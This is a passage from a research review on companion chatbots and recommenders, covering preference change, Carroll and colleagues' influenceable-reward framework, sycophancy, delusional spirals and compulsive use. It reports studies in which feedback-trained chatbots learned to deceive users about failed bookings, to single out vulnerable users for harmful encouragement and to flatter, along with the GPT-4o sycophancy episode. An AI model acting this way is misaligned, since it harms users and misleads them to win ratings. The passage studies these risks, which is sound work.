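This fits Shirali's argument that the burden on users matters. But only 15 people took part, and Compass did much of the steering for them, so the study does not show how much a simple button would achieve. Compass also worked from outside YouTube's system, which would be harder to do with a companion app that generates each reply itself.

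### If the assumptions are wrong

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences, so any enjoyment the impulsive self gets from the extra items does not count towards utility. This assumption makes a large difference to the result. In the table's p = 0.8 row, the user sees four extra items, each of which reduces utility by 1. If each item also gave them pleasure worth 0.8, and that pleasure counted, total utility would be 4.2 instead of 1. If the pleasure were worth more than 1 per item, the longer session would be better for them.

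Some researchers also doubt that people have two selves. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) treats self-control as the result of a single calculation, in which a person weighs the expected reward against the effort and what they would have to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues intend the two selves as a simplification that covers several psychological mechanisms. This objection therefore matters less to their calculations than the question of which self's enjoyment counts. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue against treating an inner rational agent as the authority on a person's interests.

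The model also assumes that using the product does not change the user, so p, q, v and W stay the same however often the person returns. But Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that habits may play a major role in overuse. A companion app might also reduce the value of the outside option if its user lost touch with friends. The formula would then give a higher utility for using the app, because the user would have less to go back to.

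The assumption that matters most for the question of harm is that users can accurately predict how much they will benefit from a session, even if they do not know p, q and v. They therefore quit as soon as their expected utility falls below zero. Individual sessions can still leave them worse off, but on average the product cannot leave them worse off than if it did not exist, though it can leave them worse off than a better version would.

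If people forecast badly, this protection disappears. Suppose p is really 0.9 but the user thinks it is 0.5. They expect a session of 6 items and a utility of 4, so they open the app. In fact, their sessions last 14 items on average and their utility is −4. They should eventually notice, but a system that keeps adapting to them could change faster than they learn.

Many people seem to know they have trouble stopping. *SwitchTube* (2026) cites a study in which people reported failing to resist media use 76% of the time, the highest rate for any temptation. It also tested a YouTube app that lets people switch between a version for focused viewing and one with the usual temptations. Users generally found that this helped them stick to their goals without stopping them from exploring. Someone who expects to give in can choose the focused version before they start, or avoid the app, as Kleinberg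 and colleagues' user would, but people who don't realise they have a problem have no reason to do either.

### The case for trusting people's choices

The economist Bernheim defended a modified version of revealed preference in 2016. The traditional version assumes that each person is the best judge of their own well-being, that their judgements come from stable and coherent preferences, and that those preferences guide their choices. If so, an economist can find out whether someone is better off with a salad than a sandwich just by asking which one they would choose.

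Bernheim rejects the second premise. He thinks people often have no overall preference until they need one, and may weigh the same considerations differently on different occasions. But he keeps a qualified version of the first premise, for two reasons. A person's life is their own, so their views about it should take priority. Their experience is also private, so other people can only guess how it feels. A provider that decided a user had enjoyed the wrong things would be relying on such a guess.

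Evidence that people make bad decisions does not necessarily show that they are wrong about what they want. Bernheim distinguishes direct judgements, about things people want for their own sake, from indirect judgements about how to get them. Someone who chooses a yellow box because they think it contains bananas, when it contains pears, is wrong about the box but not about which fruit they like. He argues that behavioural economics has found many errors in indirect judgements and none in direct ones. By this standard, if someone chats to a companion until three in the morning and fully understands how it will affect the next day, an observer who thinks they should have gone to bed simply has different priorities.

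Learning from people's choices can also benefit them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who found that personalised rankings produced substantial gains for consumers compared with a standard bestseller list, although some people gained much more than others. But economists usually estimate such gains from what people choose, so this result cannot show whether choices are a good measure of welfare.

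The alternatives have problems too. Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgements of how satisfied they are with their lives depend on what they happen to be thinking about. Surveys also produce far less data than ordinary use, and a provider that ignored behaviour would lose useful information about content that people enjoy and don't regret.

Bernheim's test still allows for Kleinberg and colleagues' concern. He would not defer to a choice based on a misunderstanding, and somebody who opens an app expecting 6 items and watches 14 has misunderstood what they were choosing. A harder case is a person who decides at nine o'clock to stop at eleven, then at eleven decides to carry on, knowing the consequences both times. When informed choices conflict like this, Bernheim accepts that the evidence may not show whether the person is better off, and he does not try to work out which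 choice reflects their true preference.

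## Can the system change what its user wants?

A person's preferences can conflict within one evening. Over months, they may also change, and the product may contribute to that change. Kleinberg and colleagues leave this possibility out of their model, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines it directly.

### Preferences that can change

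Reinforcement learning, the method behind much of the training described so far, treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the system takes an action and receives a score from a reward function, and training favours whatever behaviour earns the highest total score. The reward function represents what the person wants and normally stays the same throughout.

Carroll and colleagues model a person whose preferences can change. The person has a "cognitive state", θ, which includes anything that affects how they judge the system's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. An action can change the outside situation, the person's θ, or both, so the system's behaviour can affect how the person later judges it. The same action can score high under one θ and low under another, and the mathematics does not determine which score should count.

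The framework also defines influence. A system influences a person if their cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Nobody has to intend this. A feed that altered someone's tastes as a side effect of showing popular clips would count, as would a good language tutor.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. Bob scores the two actions as follows:

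| Action | By his original preferences | By his altered preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

Suppose that Bob's preferences at each step determine the score for that step. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward. They argue that it is close to what a recommender does when reinforcement learning trains it to maximise total engagement, since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because the original Bob is judging it. Every later one scores +100, because the altered Bob is. Over H steps, the totals are:

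do nothing every time = 10H

show conspiracy theories every time = −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

| Steps (H) | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, but one that plans three or more ahead converts him, because changing him lowers its reward once and raises it at every step afterwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person can move from one cognitive state to another but not back. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always favour the change.

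The result depends on the scores, which the researchers chose because they seemed plausible. If the altered Bob gave each conspiracy theory +20, it would take 13 steps for converting him to score higher overall than doing nothing. At +5 it never would, because doing nothing scores 10 per step. The example shows that maximising satisfaction can favour changing people against their wishes, but how easily a real feed could change a real person is an empirical question.

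One could also object that if the scores are right, Bob does better as a conspiracy theorist, by 800 to 100. Carroll and colleagues reply that these totals add up the judgements of two different outlooks as though they were on one scale, and philosophers dispute whether that makes sense even within a single life. Adding scores would also encourage exaggeration, because if the original Bob knew how they were combined, he could report −10,000 instead of −100 to protect himself, and the altered Bob could raise his scores in return.

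A second story with the same scores makes the problem harder. Diana is tired and scrolling, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she feels energised and wants the nudges, including at future times when she will be tired and won't want them. Many people would be happier about nudging Diana than about converting Bob. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so a rule based only on the scores must treat them alike.

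### Why the original preferences are not a safe standard

One solution is to judge everything by the preferences the person started with. This protects Bob if he starts with his original outlook, because showing him conspiracy theories would then score −100 every time.

Relying on Bob's initial preferences fails if he is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system. Every conspiracy theory then scores +100 and doing nothing −100. If Bob lost interest and returned to his earlier outlook, the system would still use the old scores, so it would push him back towards conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again from time to time what he wants might not help, because as long as the system kept him interested in conspiracy theories, he would ask for more of them.

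Their example closer to companion chat is a therapy chatbot whose developers fit a reward model to a user called Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when they fit it, the chatbot will keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A companion app's stored user profile could have a similar effect if it updated slowly.

Judging outcomes by a user's fixed preferences can even lead to a change that the user later hates. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. A system that scores everything by this ambition will urge him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and scores it −10 at every step, but the system keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

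### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts and how far ahead the system looks. The table gives the best policy for Bob under each one.

| Objective | Preferences used for scoring | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each step | The system converts him | Favours changing people if that makes them easier to satisfy |
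| Final reward | Those he has at the end | The system converts him | Ignores all his earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | He keeps whichever outlook he started with | Lock-in |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | The system leaves him alone | Cannot help him improve on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each step, provided the system does not alter their natural course | The system leaves him alone | Often permits little except doing nothing |
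| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | He keeps whichever outlook he started with | Ignores delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every set he could come to have must rate the system at least as highly as doing nothing | The system leaves him alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

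All eight either allow influence that looks undesirable or are so cautious that the system can do very little. Shortening the planning horizon helps in Bob's case but makes things worse in an example about clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

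They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Carroll and colleagues compare chatbot training to the final-reward objective because people usually rate a reply after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get a higher rating by influencing the person's judgement as well as by giving a better answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, with other language models playing its users. The simulated users rated its replies, and the researchers trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations, repeating the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

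They used about 128,000 different openings in four settings. At first every simulated user in each setting would reward bad behaviour, and the chatbot learned it within a few rounds:

- **Therapy-style chat.** Users said they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the chatbot well for supporting them. It learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The chatbot's booking tool failed, which users could not see. It learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
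- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the question implied, however extreme.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging a relapse, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% would. The text describing the users implied that these 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the text did not label the vulnerable users as gullible, as long as something distinguished them from the others.

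Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some cases. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from making them, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference in scores disappeared.

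These results concern how a chatbot earns good ratings, and only partly how it changes people. Users in the therapy setting already wanted to do the harmful thing, so the chatbot exploited an existing wish. The advice setting is closer to Bob's case because users were undecided. But the researchers specified that users who went ahead would have a good experience and might then rate the chatbot more highly, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and training became unstable when the researchers tried up to ten, so the experiment does not test the prediction that long planning horizons favour influence. The users were also simulated, so the results cannot show how many real people would reward such behaviour.

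### When the system cannot see what each user wants

The chatbot could single out the 2% because their background descriptions identified them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined what happens without such clues. They trained a chatbot on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The chatbot was not told which users these were, and the opening messages gave little indication. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0 to 50%; the default in the training environment they adapted is 24.6%.

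They then gave the chatbot 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault. Before training, the chatbot told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault. Training with no validation-seeking users left this share almost unchanged, and each additional 10 percentage points of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points.

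The chatbot distinguished between the two groups of posters at least as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with both. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The rate at which the chatbot sided with at-fault posters rose by 11 points among those who asked it to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask.

When users stated their goals during training, the results mostly matched the pattern Williams and colleagues found. The chatbot sided with at least 96% of people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became tougher on the others. A companion app with months of stored conversation presumably has many clues about what its user wants, while a general assistant talking to a stranger has few. Someone could receive more flattery either because the system has identified them as wanting it or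 because other users want it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested chatbots that other teams had released after similar training. Five of the six usable ones sided more often than their original models with at-fault posters who asked for honesty. The chatbots differed from those models in several ways, so the mix of users may not be the reason. The controlled experiments used simulated users and mainly one small chatbot.

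### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a case involving real users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about a day.

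User ratings were part of the cause. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and other features. OpenAI believed that together these changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. Nie and colleagues compare the episode to the bias towards flattery they found in thumbs-up ratings at Meta.

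Before the release, several expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying a release.

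A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The episode is therefore more like clickbait than like Bob's conversion, because the ratings rewarded what pleased people immediately. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report how much of the change came from ratings alone. It also gave no evidence on whether the update changed what anybody wanted. Such a change would be hard to detect after a few days.

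### What counts as escalation

Escalation is a drift towards heavier use or more intense content. The two can happen separately. One person might talk to a companion for longer every month about the same mild subjects, while another spends the same twenty minutes a day on increasingly violent stories. Heavy use that merely persists, as it did in a panel of Character.AI users, is not escalation. People can also want more of something without enjoying it more.

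A system can push a user towards wanting something new, as when a chatbot introduces sex into a conversation about work, or it can follow a gradual change that began with the user. The two are hard to tell apart in a chat log because each message responds to the one before.

### Sexual and violent content

The clearest reports of a system pushing users towards sexual content come from users of Replika. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) analysed user reviews describing unwanted sexual behaviour by the chatbot, which often continued after users showed discomfort. In 93 cases, 11.6% of the total, users complained that the chatbot started a romantic or sexual conversation and the app then asked them to pay for a subscription to continue it. The complaints came from people who did not want the content, so they show that the system made conversations more sexual, but not that it changed anyone's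 tastes. They also don't show how common the experience was among all users.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined Reddit posts by Character.AI users and found a small group who were surprised or annoyed at how easily the chatbots turned to sex. One was distressed by a chatbot's description of coercion. Far more users were frustrated that the chatbots were not sexual enough, and they exchanged ways of getting around the company's filters. These users were pushing for sexual content while the company resisted. Some of them may have wanted it from the first day, in which case their requests would not be a sign of escalation.

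*Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) studied companion conversations that users had posted online. About 27% contained extremely harmful content, a category covering harassment, violence, sexual material and self-harm, and the share rose over time. The chatbots matched their users' levels of harassment, sexual content and hate speech, and played along with spikes in harmful content in 45 to 70% of cases. They seem to have followed their users more than led them. But users chose which conversations to post, so the sample may not be typical. The rise was also measured across all posts, so it could come from new users or changing fashions even if no individual's conversations became more extreme.

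Pornography already raises this question. A viewer who developed tolerance would need more intense material to get the same effect. If this happened with a fixed library, the change would come from the viewer, although a recommender could speed it up. A generator could also make something slightly more intense than anything in the library. Studies of pornography could therefore show whether tastes escalate, but not how much a generator would add to the escalation.

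Audits of video recommenders can use automated accounts that follow a fixed viewing rule to test whether the recommendations become more extreme. These audits can't show whether the recommendations change what people want, because the accounts have no tastes to change. To measure both, a study would have to vary the recommendations that real people receive and then see what they choose when the system stops steering them.

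### Delusional conversations

The most detailed records are of delusions, and they come mainly from general assistants. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. Many participants came from a support group, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common such cases are.

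After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages at a similar point. The chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after the user did so. The chatbot's romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have talked for longer and become more romantic. Moore and colleagues accept that the topics could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

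The researchers also confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts about other people. They report that the chatbot encouraged these thoughts in a third of cases, although one passage of the paper gives the figure as 17%.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) tries to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. It also covers 19 people and over 390,000 messages, so the logs are presumably the same. It estimates how strongly delusional content from each side predicted later delusional content from that side and from the other. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while its effect on them lasted longer. The largest effect was the chatbot's on itself, as delusional content in its messages carried over into later ones. The paper compares this to a flywheel, which keeps turning after a person stops pushing it.

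This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot can sustain an escalation that its user may have started. But the estimates come from a statistical model of what happened in a few severe cases. They cannot show what those people would have come to believe without a chatbot, the comparison that Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence requires.

Tests with scripted or simulated users let researchers compare chatbots under similar conditions. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) ran 810 simulated conversations and found that concerning replies increased as the conversations went on, most steeply when the simulated user had symptoms of mania or psychosis. But some conversations stayed at low risk throughout, and in others the risk rose and then fell.

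The choice of chatbot also matters. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT reinforced delusions about a third as strongly with GPT-5 as with GPT-4o, and escalated them about a sixth as strongly. The two models behaved alike for the first few turns and diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation, so a short test would have missed most of the difference. GPT-5 did little better than GPT-4o when the conversation began as open-ended intellectual exploration. *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests chatbots on real users' conversations, found in August 2026 that current models still showed behaviour typical of delusional spirals.

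*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) compared companion apps' replies to simulated people who were thinking about harming themselves with their replies to others who had begun to plan it. The apps did worse at the planning stage. In 170 of 240 planning-stage trials, they glorified or normalised the harm, moved the person closer to acting, or gave information about methods. They also presented themselves as a substitute for professional care far more often than at the earlier stage, though they shamed people less. The researchers chose each simulated person's stage, so the test shows how the apps respond to someone who is getting worse, but not whether they make people worse.

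## Do people become compulsive users of AI companions?

Compulsive use is use that continues against the user's own intention to stop or cut down. Chats with a companion that grow longer and more intense every month are not enough to show this, because the user may be content with them. In one recent follow-up survey, about 6% of AI users scored high enough to suggest a problem of this kind. Experiments have shown that warm chatbots can leave people wanting more contact while enjoying it slightly less, and that a clingy reply can keep people typing after they have said goodbye. No experiment has yet followed people long enough to see whether these effects lead to a lasting loss of control.

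### How researchers measure problematic use

Most researchers study a broader category called problematic use. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, define it as a pattern of use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. The idea comes from questionnaires about the internet, smartphones and gaming, whose designers had borrowed from the criteria for diagnosing addiction to drugs and other addictive behaviour. These questionnaires look for much the same signs:

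- thinking about the activity all the time
- distress when it is unavailable
- needing more of it to get the same satisfaction
- losing control over the time spent
- doing worse socially, at work or in education
- losing interest in other activities
- using it to escape or relieve a low mood

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, an 11-item questionnaire by Yu and colleagues, applies this list to chatbots. Its items cover difficulty regulating use, interference with tasks and sleep, hiding use from others, and turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. In their tests, people with higher scores also reported more depression and psychological distress. This suggests the scale measures more than frequent use, but it doesn't show whether chatbot use caused the distress or resulted from it.

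Some of these signs are much closer to compulsion than others. Losing control over the time spent is almost the definition of compulsion, but using a chatbot to lift a low mood is weaker evidence of it, since people phone their friends for the same reason. Researchers usually add up or average the answers, so somebody could get a middling score from the milder items alone without ever trying to stop.

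### The dispute over "addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid concept. As Suh and colleagues summarise the objection, researchers should not treat intensive use as a disorder without clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and trouble functioning in daily life. They think this caution is especially necessary with chatbots, because heavy use may be deliberate and controlled. A programmer who consulted a chatbot all day, relied on it more every month and felt lost during an outage would show several of the listed signs of addiction just by doing their job.

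Researchers have had the same argument about social media. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) points out that the leading questionnaires take their criteria from substance use disorders and combine the answers into a single total. Researchers then use that total to identify problem users and estimate how many there are. If the items don't all measure the same thing, the estimate means little. People use the word "addicted" even more loosely in everyday speech. Kirk and colleagues cite a survey in which half of Americans described themselves as addicted to their phones.

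Other researchers do use the language of addiction. *Frictionless Love* (2026), a study of the roles that AI companions play for their users, such as soulmate or guide, reports harms that fit the signs of behavioural addiction, including mood modification, deep attachment and damage to real-life relationships. The University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes 2026 research in which some people had developed addictive patterns that affected their daily lives, and suggests that chatbot design may be partly responsible.

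Mood modification and attachment are weak evidence by the critics' standard, because a good novel can change a person's mood and a good friendship can involve both. Damage to relationships and daily life is stronger evidence, though it still matters whether the person has tried to cut down. The dispute is mainly about diagnosis. Someone who resolves every night to stop at eleven but is still chatting at two is a compulsive user in the sense used here, whether or not a psychiatrist would call it an addiction.

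### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. People usually want more of what they enjoy, but they can also keep wanting something as they enjoy it less. In severe addictions, people may go on pursuing a drug or a bet that gives them less and less pleasure, even when it badly damages their health or livelihood. Kirk and colleagues describe a milder and more common version, in which the activity does little direct harm but takes time away from sleep, exercise or friends.

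The distinction between wanting and liking matters for private feedback because many of the signals record wanting. A return visit shows that somebody wanted to come back, but not that they enjoyed the visit. A rating given straight after a chat is closer to a measure of liking. If people can come to want a product more while enjoying it less, a product trained on return visits could have excellent engagement figures while becoming harder to stop using and less enjoyable.

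### The trial of relationship-seeking AI

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's warmth can separate the two. They needed to control that warmth precisely, and did so with a steering vector. A language model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

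new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The researchers trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply tried to build a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. Adding the vector makes relationship-building replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely. The multiplier λ sets the strength. The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five values of λ: −1 (the coldest and most formal), −0.5, 0 (the ordinary model), 0.5 and 1 (the warmest).

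Written instructions can also make a chatbot warmer or colder, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a less friendly manner, models following written instructions dropped about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the strongly steered model's score changed by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. As the researchers raised λ from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than they used in the trial, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89%. The trial therefore can't show whether people responded to warmth, sycophancy or both.

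The main trial began with 2,028 adults, representative of the UK census, who chatted for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a level of chatbot warmth and either emotional and personal topics or UK policy to discuss. Half of the chatbots could remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session of 30 to 40 minutes and answered another survey about a month later.

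**Liking.** After each chat, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session they found the relationship-seeking versions (the two positive settings) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (the two negative settings). By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Around half of this narrowing came from ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions, which rose by 0.19 points a session. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or roughly 3 points over the month, so people enjoyed them a little less by the end. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

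Kirk and colleagues measured wanting by asking participants each week how far they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This feeling, which they call separation distress, averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking chatbots. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all the groups, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. The rise came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access for good, so it may partly be a reaction to the end of the study.

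Results on two further measures were more mixed. After a month, people who had used relationship-seeking chatbots were 6 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later. The researchers also let everyone say goodbye to their chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% did so, but on average people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking chatbots than to relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

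Liking, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate level of warmth, around λ = 0.5, and the warmest chatbot put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaves like their chatbot at λ = 0.28, which is fairly close to the level that had the greatest effect.

Kirk and colleagues accept that fading excitement and growing attachment also happen in good marriages. But they also asked people how connected and understood they felt, and those ratings fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer chatbots. People who are becoming close friends would normally feel better understood over time.

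### How many people wanted more and liked it less

Averages can hide differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |

The 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. The researchers would expect one extra person to show this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Combined with their reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of roughly 25% and 21% respectively, so most of the people who showed the pattern with a relationship-seeking chatbot would probably have shown it with the other kind too.

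The difference was larger between people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot and people who discussed politics with one that wasn't relationship-seeking. The first combination is the closest to a companion app. The researchers would expect one extra case for every 11 people in the first group, which implies rates of roughly 27% and 18%.

The 23% of participants who fit the profile did not necessarily become dependent. The classification depends on the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking fell by a point or two would count if their sadness rose slightly. The largest group of participants liked and wanted the chatbot more over time. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

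The researchers could not observe compulsive use directly because they set the timetable and paid people to follow it. Participants could not stay up all night with the chatbot, and those who lost interest could not stop using it without leaving the study. The researchers had to use sadness and stated intentions as proxies for behaviour. The results show that one of the conditions for compulsive use can appear in ordinary adults within a month, but not how often it leads people to break their own resolutions.

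The comparison with the single-session group needs particular caution because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one study or the other. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye to the chatbot after a month of chats as after one session, which fits the idea that attachment grows with exposure. But although both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, those willing to chat every weekday for a month may have differed from those who signed up for a single session.

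The month of conversation brought little lasting benefit or harm. People felt slightly better after chatting with a relationship-seeking chatbot than with a relationship-avoiding one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but the mood gains from relationship-seeking chatbots shrank over time. By the end, the type of chatbot had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People who discussed emotional topics finished with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The politics group did better than the single-session group, while the emotional-topics group did no worse. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional chats may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere. This explanation again relies on the comparison that was not randomised.

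### Why memory made so little difference

In the month-long trial, giving a chatbot summaries of the person's earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. Half of the chatbots received these summaries, which included facts about the person, their feelings and the advice they had already been given. The trial did not support the concern that personalisation makes chatbots more attractive.

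People did notice when the AI had memory. Asked whether it seemed to remember previous conversations, they gave an average of 84 out of 100 when it could and 33 when it could not. Relationship-seeking chatbots seemed more personalised even without memory. Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth creates an illusion of being known, in which case real memory would add little. Memory did have small effects on how people saw the chatbot. It moved their view about 3 points along a scale from tool to friend, while relationship-seeking behaviour moved it by more than 14.

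This result is useful evidence against the simplest fear about personalisation, that people keep using a companion mainly because it remembers their secrets. It is much less informative about companions that adapt to each user's responses. The chatbot had notes about each person, but nobody had trained it to use that person's ratings, replies and return visits to become more appealing to them. Its memories also covered only about twenty short chats on topics from a menu, while a companion app may store years of conversations. The trial also did not examine videos made to suit one viewer, which are more heavily personalised than a chat that draws on past conversations.

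### Heavier use in the ChatGPT trial

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, as part of a project that also analysed OpenAI's own logs. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, which produced more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or whatever they liked).

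The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot) and problematic use (excessive and compulsive use with bad consequences). In the October 2025 revision of the paper, they report that the assigned conditions, including a more expressive voice and more personal topics, had no significant effects on these outcomes.

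The first version, from March 2025, gave a different impression. It reported that people who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for how long each person chatted. But the assigned condition affected how long people chatted, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen for their group, while someone who talked to the engaging voice for six minutes was about average. Adjusting for time compares these two people, so it mixes the effect of the voice with a difference in enthusiasm, which random assignment is supposed to prevent.

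In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. But nobody assigned them to use it more. A person whose relationship ended in the second week might feel lonelier and turn to ChatGPT more often, even if the chatbot did them no harm or helped a little. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this can't account for what happened later in the month. The starting scores for dependence and problematic use came from the end of the first week, when the chatbot could already have influenced them.

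The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. To find out whether heavy use causes harm, researchers would have to assign some people to chat much more than others, or ask a randomly chosen half of heavy users to cut down.

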